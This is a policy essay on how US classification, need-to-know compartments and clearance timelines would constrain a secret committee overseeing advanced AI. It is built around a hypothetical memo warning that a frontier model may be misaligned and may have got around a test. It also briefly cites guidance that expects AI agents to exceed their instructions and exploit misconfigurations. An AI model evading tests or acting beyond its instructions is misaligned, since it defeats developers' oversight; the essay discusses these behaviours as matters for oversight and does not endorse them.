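# Secrecy and classification as constraints on oversight committees for advanced AI

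## What a secret oversight committee is and which rules bind it

An oversight committee for advanced AI is a small body of government officials, company leaders or both that decides whether a very capable AI system may be trained further, used or released. If its subject is classified, meaning that a government has formally marked the information because disclosure would harm national security, the committee must follow classification rules as well as its own charter. Those rules largely determine who can sit on the committee, what each member can read, whom members can ask for help, and what a member who loses a vote can do next. The rules are much older than AI, and in the United States they developed around weapons and espionage.

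Secret oversight of advanced AI is no longer a remote prospect. Patell and Guest (2026) think the US government may become more closely intertwined with AI companies (*Demonstrating Restraint*). An executive order of June 2026 already provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

A hypothetical committee of ten, made up of officials and leaders of a single AI company, can illustrate the rules. The company's own researchers send it a memo warning that the company's best model may be misaligned, meaning that it may be pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The members have only days to decide whether to stop using the model. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a very similar fictional committee.

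### One memo, from its marking to its reader

American secrecy rules rest almost entirely on executive orders, which a president can rewrite without Congress. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) gives nuclear weapons information as the main exception, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats that Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. In 1994, however, Congress instructed the President to set binding procedures for access to classified information (U.S. Code, *Procedures*, 2014). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, presidential orders typically define who may classify information, which levels and markings exist, who may have access, and how information becomes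 public again.

The order is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama issued in December 2009. The copy cited here comes from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the whole classification system.

The researcher who has just finished the memo cannot classify it on her own authority. The power to classify information in the first instance, called original classification, belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads, and officials who hold it by designation or written delegation. An Air Force notice of August 2026 put their number in the hundreds, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. They may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. It is unclear whether a private company's internal memo qualifies, so this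 example assumes that the company works under a government contract and that the memo does qualify.

The official must then be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The size of the expected damage fixes the level:

| Level | Damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Confidential | damage |
| Secret | serious damage |
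| Top Secret | exceptionally grave damage |

If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, the official must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

If nobody has ruled on this kind of information before, the researcher has to protect the memo as though it were classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The committee has less time than that, so its members could easily vote before any official has decided whether the memo is classified. In a program that has run for a while, she would more likely consult a classification guide, an approved list of which facts are secret and at what level, and copy the right marking onto the memo. Officials call this derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all marking. Harper gives figures of 58,501 original decisions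 and 49 million derivative ones for 2017. The oversight office has published no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were so poor.

An original classification marking shows the level, who classified the document, the agency it came from, when the secrecy should end, and a brief reason. If the classifying official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Each portion of the text is also marked with its own level, so a paragraph that names the model might be unclassified while the next one, on how the model got around a test, is Top Secret.

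Officials also may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or organization embarrassment. They therefore may not classify the memo just because it shows that the company botched its training run. The ban does little when a document is both embarrassing and dangerous to publish. People with lawful access to a document can challenge its marking, and the agency must offer them an impartial review, protection from retribution, and a further appeal to an interagency panel, but this procedure is not open to people who have never seen the document.

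Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions that a committee member must meet before reading a classified memo. First, an agency head, or someone acting for the agency head, must have found the member eligible for access, which is what people ordinarily mean by a security clearance. Second, the member must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Third, the member must have a need-to-know, which means that someone within the executive branch has determined that the member requires this specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Chief executives and generals on the committee still need that determination, even if they hold a Top Secret clearance.

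Top Secret is the highest classification level, so officials who want tighter control limit who may read the information. A compartment is a body of classified information open only to the people on its own access list. Officials "read in" each new person, who usually signs a further secrecy agreement. Compartments are routine, although the order does not define the term. A special access program is more formal and has stricter safeguards and access requirements than the classification level alone would require. Only six senior officials or their principal deputies, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one, unless the President authorizes someone else. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access criteria would not protect it. They must also keep the number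 of readers reasonably small and review each program every year. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may restrict the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone.

A member who has read the memo is still bound by its restrictions afterward. Notes that summarize the memo carry the same markings, and the member must confirm a colleague's clearance and need-to-know before showing them to that colleague. Some secrecy agreements also require prepublication review, which means submitting a draft article, speech or memoir to the agency before anyone else sees it. The procedure for challenging a marking does not cover these drafts. Apart from any criminal liability, penalties for unauthorized disclosure range from a reprimand to removal from office and loss of access.

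### Four restrictions, and the privacy of the vote

The word "secret" may refer to any of four restrictions on such a committee, and one could apply without the others.

Secrecy from the public determines whether the members may announce the memo or their decision about it. It also affects what information reaches them, because a researcher elsewhere who had seen a similar model misbehave in a similar way would have no particular reason to write to the committee.

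Keeping a classified document from the rest of government takes an extra step. An agency that holds one may ordinarily pass it to another agency without asking the originator, as long as the recipients meet the three conditions. Agency heads are supposed to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify. Sharing is more restricted if the originator has marked the document as needing its consent, or if someone has put the subject into a compartment or a special access program. So a Top Secret stamp alone would not keep the memo from, say, lawyers at the Justice Department. Someone would have to choose to withhold it from them, and that choice determines which other officials can check the researchers' claim, or object, before the vote.

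Compartments inside the project can limit what a committee member learns from the memo. The memo might rest on test logs in one compartment and concern a military use of the model in another. A member could then receive the conclusion without having access to either compartment. The researchers might not know what the model does for the military, which matters a good deal in judging what would be lost by switching it off.

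Committee members may also be barred from consulting outsiders, even on questions that none of them can answer. Suppose a member wants to call a specialist at a university. If the specialist has no clearance, the ordinary rules forbid any call that would reveal classified content. If she has one, the rules can allow the call if an official decides that she needs to know, but the committee might still forbid it under a rule of its own. When there is an imminent threat to life, or in defense of the homeland, an agency head or a designee may authorize disclosure to people who would not otherwise be eligible. The committee's members could not grant themselves this exception by voting, even unanimously. A ban on consultation can also apply when the subject is not secret. Jurors, for example, may not discuss a case with anyone outside the jury, even though the trial is usually public.

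Deliberative secrecy, by contrast, covers what the members say to one another and how they vote. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) uses the US Supreme Court as an example. Everybody knows that the justices discuss cases in private, and the arrangement seems to sustain reasoned argument. The ten members could publish the memo, invite any expert they liked, and still keep their vote secret. The usual argument for this privacy is that people speak more freely when their words won't appear in the newspaper, but that argument does not support any of the four restrictions above. Pozen also argues that partly concealing what officials said is enough to let them speak candidly, so there is no need to conceal that they met.

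### Deep and shallow secrets

His larger subject is how much outsiders know about their own ignorance. The idea comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who wrote about private disputes in 1988. An employee faces a shallow secret if she knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but does not know what the boss said there. She can then decide whether to try to find out. If she does not know the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and it does not occur to her to look.

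Pozen adapts this to governments, where a secret has no single keeper or target. He calls a government secret deep when a few officials in similar positions hide its existence from citizens and the rest of the government, so nobody outside the group can learn, check or influence what it does with the information. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something relevant from them and can estimate roughly what it is. Most secrets fall between the two, and he places them by how many people know that something is being withheld, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

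The ten-member committee could rank almost anywhere on these measures. If the government had announced the committee and its remit, the memo would be a fairly shallow secret even if every word of it were Top Secret, because a journalist or a legislator could still ask whether any warnings had arrived. If the government instead ran the committee as an unacknowledged special access program, whose existence is itself classified, nobody outside would know to ask.

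It matters what kinds of people know a secret, as well as how many. Pozen gives the example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leadership and a few people in the White House. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers also knew, the likely outcome may change a great deal, because their main job is to enforce the law and they may try to have the plot called off. A committee of officials and company leaders has some of this variety, though all ten members may have reasons to want the model kept running. The committee does worse on timing. Disclosure makes a secret shallower mainly if it comes while outsiders can still influence the policy, and here that period lasts a few days. A full public account a month later would come too late to affect this decision.

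Whether a secret counts as deep or shallow also depends on how broadly one describes it, a difficulty that Pozen admits he cannot fully resolve. During the Second World War everyone assumed that the United States was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at a nuclear one, so the atomic bomb was a shallow secret when described as a new weapon and a deep one when described as a nuclear weapon. The same applies to the memo. An outsider can predict that the committee discusses risks from AI models, but knowing this gives only slight notice that the model in use this week may be working against its developers.

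Pozen thinks that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, because outsiders cannot contribute or object, and insiders never hear from people who know something useful but have no prompt to come forward. He allows that some policies work only if nobody suspects them, such as the assassination plot, or a health agency's temporary silence about a new virus to avoid a panic while it works out how the virus spreads. Even a vague hint can help an adversary who is piecing fragments together. He answers that this defense of deep secrecy makes the keepers of the secret the judges of whether secrecy produced a better result, and that judgment involves values as well as technical skill. His argument is strong, but it doesn't rest on measurement. Pozen concedes that testing it would be quite a challenge, since researchers could study deep secrets only after they had come out, and could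 never be sure how those compare with the ones that have not.

Shallow secrets can also be harmful. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor writing later in the *Washington University Law Review*, draws attention to those that conceal illegal or potentially illegal government conduct. In such cases, officials continue to withhold information even though people know they are withholding something.

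## How frontier AI becomes classified and what the secrecy protects

Officials could classify the memo in the example only because the company that produced it had a government contract. Most work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, starts without such a contract. A company pays for the research, owns the results and decides what to publish. The US government has several ways to impose secrecy on this work, and each covers a different part of it.

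### From a private laboratory to a classified file

A contract is the most straightforward route to classification. An agency that hires a company for classified work tells it which information to protect and at what level, and the company accepts secure premises and inspections. Whatever its staff then produce for the agency meets the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy organization, OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. Such a contract doesn't necessarily make the underlying model secret, since the company built it for its other customers too. A version trained on military data is more likely to be classified, as is a log of what officers asked the model to do.

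Classification through government contracts is likely to become more common. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Without a contract, the ownership condition is an obstacle to classification. An agency that borrows a company's model for testing can classify what its own testers write, but it does not obviously gain ownership or control of what the company knows about the model. The same weakness could therefore be Top Secret in the agency's report and unclassified in the company's records. Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, but they could easily show one for research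 on a model that can break into computers.

Nuclear information follows a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to review it, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such data "born secret", and the government has long held that the rule covers work by private citizens who never had access to government files. The rule could already apply to an AI model's output if the model worked out how to build an atomic bomb. Congress would have to pass a new law to extend it to AI research in general, and Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for such a law. Lawmakers would have a hard time deciding what the law should cover, because few people outside the weapons business need to know how to shape a plutonium core, but a method for training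 a better military model can usually also be used to train a better office assistant.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work, but only through the patent system. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor may claim compensation and faces prison for willful disclosure. Several thousand such orders are in force. A company can mostly avoid these orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents, which many AI companies have commercial reasons to do anyway.

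### What the First Amendment leaves open

Even a properly classified document is hard to suppress once it reaches someone who never promised the government to keep it secret. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

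The born-secret rule came closest to a full test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after others printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work. An official who wanted to silence an independent AI laboratory could cite the injunction, but it is a weak precedent, and it concerned thermonuclear weapons, not AI.

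Courts have not settled how these cases apply to AI. A paper describing an algorithm has a good claim to protection, because people read and argue about algorithms. The claim is weaker for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because people don't send files of weights to communicate ideas. A court might well uphold a ban on publishing weights even though it would strike down a ban on discussing training methods.

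A secrecy agreement removes much of this protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his earnings from a book because he had broken his promise to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Secrecy imposed by contract is therefore the easiest kind to defend in court, and it binds the researchers who would know whether a model is dangerous.

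### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), largely avoids these difficulties. It makes the government's own testing secret, but the text published in the Federal Register does not classify any company's research or claim the power to do so.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". That determination belongs to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts communications and protects government systems. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's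 science and technology assistant and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The most natural reading is that he sets the threshold. It is less clear who decides whether a particular model meets it, since a later clause only lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether theirs qualifies. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If the assessments are classified, recipients would ordinarily need clearances.

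The same section provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come considerably later than release to partners. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft had allowed 90 days. Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the company's secrets from government staff during the access.

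The section does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, an online legal forum, published an argument that the President had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one.

The order also leaves out most of what the ten-member committee would need. It has no procedure for stopping a dangerous model, and its benchmarks measure whether a model can attack computer systems, so a misaligned model may still score low on them. JURIST reported that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs a congressional AI caucus, complained on the day of signing about the lack of guidance on what would happen after the tests found a threat.

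### From June to December

The government also has other means of controlling a release. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from the public. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The stated concerns included a possible way around the model's safeguards, though there was dispute about how serious it was, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defense institute. The models were unavailable for nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

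Export controls can restrict who may receive a technology without classifying it. They rest on a statute, and the promise not to require licenses does not mention them, a gap that the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out in its commentary on the order.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. Wider release followed after Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved it. The Center for American Progress concludes from these episodes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its evidence for pressure is mostly the sequence of events, but the sequence is hard to explain any other way, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product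 for nineteen days will think carefully before refusing a request. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one administration could take it with almost no public explanation.

The departments met their August 1 deadline, but the White House declined to publish the resulting framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Officials could therefore release the framework without declassifying anything. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is a shallow secret in Pozen's terms, because the public knows that it exists and roughly what it is for.

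Later reports added little about its contents. At the end of August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know by then: which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are one critic's view.)

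### Dean Ball's objection and the administration's reasons

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the administration's 2025 AI policy, opposed the order from the start. In a post quoted in the Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*, he called it a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". Three weeks later, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a licensing regime now existed in practice and that nobody knew its requirements. Even the administration, he wrote, seemed unable to name the safety standards that would satisfy it.

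On a podcast summarized in Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, Ball also objected that the testing would be mostly classified and run by the intelligence community, when civilian standards bodies could have done it. He estimated that about 15 people without much background in AI were improvising the policy. He argued that an agency that wants a model for its own operations is also a customer, which makes its judgment about who else may have the model suspect. He warned that a few government institutions could end up controlling access to frontier AI, whichever party is in office. Ball now works for OpenAI, which has an interest in releasing models freely, but he made the core of the argument before he joined.

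The administration defends the order mainly by citing its general purpose. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. IAPP reported that a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security. These are reasons for testing models before release, but neither they nor the order explains why the thresholds have to be secret.

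Commentators have suggested possible reasons for the secrecy. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the government may simply want a confidential cyber test. That would make sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks the program is meant to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber techniques, which any government would keep private. He also suspects that there is little to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

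The most useful reply comes from De Mooy, a policy consultant who accepts that security review before release is reasonable but points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the key length of an encryption product, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, and foreign governments learned little about what American analysts could do. A published threshold for AI would probably be vaguer, because no single number measures cyber skill. The government would therefore have reason to revise it often, but would not need to keep it secret.

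### Two bodies with broader remits

The NSA's process is a test program. Two other bodies look more like committees.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) summarizes the force's job as coordinating federal policy and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). By mid-October, it had started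 work and told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The administration's AI task force met on December 3 with the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September, and the White House published the dates they agreed on. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The task force's leadership, task and some of its dealings are therefore public. It is not known whether its internal discussions or any part of its report will be classified, and having an intelligence chief in charge does not necessarily mean they will be.

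Congress ordered the other body in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy. The act requires the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast where AI is heading, propose policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, and report to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027. Given who its members are, they will presumably discuss classified intelligence about foreign programs. Neither body is known to have the power to stop a company from training or using a model.

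### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping frontier AI secret is serious, and much of it would apply even to an administration that published every rule it could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Training a frontier model takes vast computing power and a large research staff, but anyone who copies the weights can run the finished model. A rival state could steal a model that had cost an American company billions to develop. The loss would be greater if the model could do AI research, because the thief could put many copies of it to work on a successor.

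Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about algorithmic methods. A better training method gets the same result from less computing, so a rival who learns it gains roughly as much as it would from a much larger data center. He thought the leading companies were poorly defended against a determined foreign intelligence service and could not fix this without the government's help. He also argued that secrecy matters for safety. When researchers find a problem, a country that is well ahead can pause for some months without losing its lead. If a theft has erased that lead, the people deciding whether to pause have to assume that the rival will keep going.

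Dangerous capabilities are a more immediate reason for secrecy. A model that can find flaws in widely used software can also help attackers find them, but defenders who have some warning can repair the flaws first. The Lexington Institute describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview to help them secure critical software. Secrecy for this purpose needs to last only until the flaws are repaired.

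Hiding how close a US project is to a decisive advantage might also prevent, or at least delay, an attack by a rival. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that a rival who believed the United States was about to gain such an advantage would have strong reasons to sabotage the project, and that data centers were vulnerable to cheap attacks.

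Officials can later publish what they withhold today, but nobody can recall a stolen file. This is probably the most persuasive argument for secrecy, though the committee faces a similar risk. If secrecy keeps away the one person who would have spotted an error, and the members leave a misaligned model running, declassifying the memo afterward won't undo the harm.

### What the Soviet Union got from Los Alamos

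The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the usual model for a secret AI effort. The Soviet Union penetrated it even though it had advantages that no AI company has, including wartime censorship and an isolated laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the army read the mail.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, after the Americans accepted British assurances about him. He worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives until it detonates. In June 1945, weeks before the bomb's first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he arrived, independently passed on information about implosion, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of parts. Moscow could check each account against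 the others. All three men had authorized access, so the fences and censors aimed at outsiders did little to stop them. Stalin's government learned details of a bomb that was kept secret from most of Congress.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. How much time the spies saved is uncertain. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without them the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Even with the stolen documents, the Soviet program still had to find uranium and build reactors. Secrecy may still have helped, since more open publication might have aided the Soviet program sooner, and Germany never obtained the design.

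Secrecy also helped reveal the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. This complicates the argument about an adversary's reaction, because a sudden silence from the leading AI companies would be at least as conspicuous today. A rival that could no longer follow American progress might well assume the Americans were far ahead.

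Theft is more worrying for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb. Building a bomb from a stolen design still took years of industrial work, but a thief with the weights needs only enough computers to run them.

### Four kinds of information

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some information than for the rest, and the people who mark documents can treat the two differently.

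Weights deserve the strictest protection because a thief gains a working model immediately and the owner may never notice. Protecting them hinders oversight little, because a reviewer can question a model on a machine the company controls, or examine its internal workings there under supervision, without taking a copy.

Methods are harder to guard because the essential idea may fit in a few sentences, which an employee can memorize and take with him, as Fuchs could have done. A stolen method gives the adversary a shortcut to training its own models, but the advantage lasts only until its researchers find the same idea or a better one. Reviewers sometimes need to know the method because how a company trained a model affects what may have gone wrong with it.

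The sensitivity of a capability result depends on how much detail it reveals. Knowing that a model can do something tells an adversary that the goal is reachable, which can be valuable, but knowing the exact technique is more valuable. Officials separated the two in a joint statement published on December 2, 2026, by the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA. They confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use and said that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. They did not name the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reported. A bank could begin planning its upgrade, but an attacker still had to work out which systems were vulnerable. However, outside cryptographers could not check the officials' assessment of the threat.

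Safety arguments are usually the least useful material to an adversary. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and some researchers want companies to publish theirs. Parts of a safety case would help an attacker, particularly the known gaps in monitoring. The general reasoning would mostly help a rival make its own models safer, which is hardly a loss if a misaligned model could do damage worldwide, wherever it is. The NSA seems comfortable with some openness here. In October it joined CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. The practices include expecting that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

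The memo contains several of these kinds. A paragraph on the training method and another on exactly how the model got around a test could reasonably stay secret for years. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the warning that the researchers think their best one may be misaligned. But the rival would learn that the Americans might be about to stop using theirs, and could exploit that until they decided. This is a reason to keep the warning out of the newspapers for a few days, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an expert at another laboratory whom the government already trusts with secrets.

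## Security clearances and who may take part

A committee that wanted a second opinion on the memo would do best to ask an expert who already has a clearance. Few AI researchers have one, and the government cannot clear more of them in the days before the vote unless someone very senior intervenes.

### From sponsor to revocation

People can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that does classified work, sponsors them for a particular job. A university researcher who wanted to be on call for an emergency could not get cleared in advance just by volunteering.

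The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages about past addresses, jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know her.

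Other officials, called adjudicators, then decide. They apply thirteen guidelines, which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information. They weigh the whole record, so an old debt that the applicant is paying off may not matter much. But they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which means denying the clearance in close cases.

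A favorable clearance decision makes a person eligible for access to classified information. To enter a compartment, she must also be nominated, and the people who control the compartment must approve her. Some programs also require a polygraph test.

The government keeps checking people after it clears them. Under continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigation every few years, automated searches of records send alerts to security staff. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, an open alert can stop someone from joining a special access program, and contractors complained at a recent meeting that they had no reliable timetable for resolving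 one. The committee could therefore find a cleared specialist but be unable to add her to its list because of an unresolved alert.

Executive Order 12968, which Bill Clinton issued in 1995, sets the usual procedure for revoking a security clearance. The holder normally gets written reasons, a chance to reply, the right to a lawyer at her own expense, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people. An agency can suspend her access before any of this happens, and its head can withhold a step by personally certifying that providing it would damage national security. These rights apply only to eligibility for access, so an official who decides that a holder no longer needs to know about a program can remove her from its access list without this procedure, even though she still has her clearance.

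### Eight months against a few days

The latest averages for contractors' staff, which ClearanceJobs reported from figures the investigating agency presented, are as follows:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

The committee has to decide within days, so its deadline would normally pass before an investigator had even opened the specialist's file.

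Other official figures are much lower because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 60 days for the investigation alone in the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases. If its cases were otherwise the same as the contractors', the slowest tenth would have to average about 430 days to produce an overall mean of 97. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups differ. The slow cases matter for AI oversight because they are likely to include applicants with foreign ties, whose records and relatives abroad investigators have to check. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days from start to finish for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases in an earlier quarter, so at least part of the rise to 243 reflects a change of method. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that average times for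 initial Top Secret clearances lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

Some routes are faster than waiting for a full clearance. About 80 percent of the workers going through vetting can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only about half the agencies supplied data. That decision doesn't let them read classified papers, but an agency can grant an interim clearance for that after checking the form, fingerprints and some records, while the full investigation continues. An interim clearance normally doesn't give access to compartmented information, and the agency can withdraw it without the usual appeal. Executive Order 12968 also lets officials give someone who is already cleared up to 180 days of access at a higher level if an unusual need arises. A specialist with a Secret clearance could read a Top Secret memo that way.

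A president can grant access faster still. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump granted interim Top Secret clearances, including access to compartmented intelligence, to new White House staff on a list from his counsel. The clearances took effect immediately, before the usual investigations were complete, and lasted up to six months. So the 243 days are not fixed, and the White House could probably clear a particular AI researcher within a day if it wanted to. But she would then owe her access to the people whose program she was reviewing, which would be awkward if she concluded that they should shut the model down.

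The easiest people to appoint are those who already have clearances. Moving one of them to a new organization within the Department of War takes about two days, which is fast enough for the committee. However, most of these people work for the government or for companies that sell to it. The timetable therefore favors advisers who have reason to stay on good terms with the government, whatever the committee's chair prefers.

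### How citizenship shrinks the pool

Only American citizens can hold a full clearance. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency with compelling reasons may give a foreign citizen with special expertise limited access to one project. The agency cannot share anything that the United States would not release to that person's country, and investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life. Contractors' employees can receive such access only up to the Secret level. Close allies can vouch for their own citizens under separate agreements, but Chinese citizens have no comparable route.

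Naturalized citizens are eligible for clearances, but under the guideline on foreign influence, adjudicators must consider whether relatives or property abroad could expose an applicant to pressure, and which country is involved. An applicant with parents in Beijing can get a clearance, but has to overcome a doubt that would not arise if the parents lived in Ohio.

These rules would matter less if most people in the field were American-born. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, traced researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for its *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024). Of the top researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The figures are four years old, and a first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, since some foreigners earn first degrees in America and some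 graduates of Chinese universities are now American citizens.

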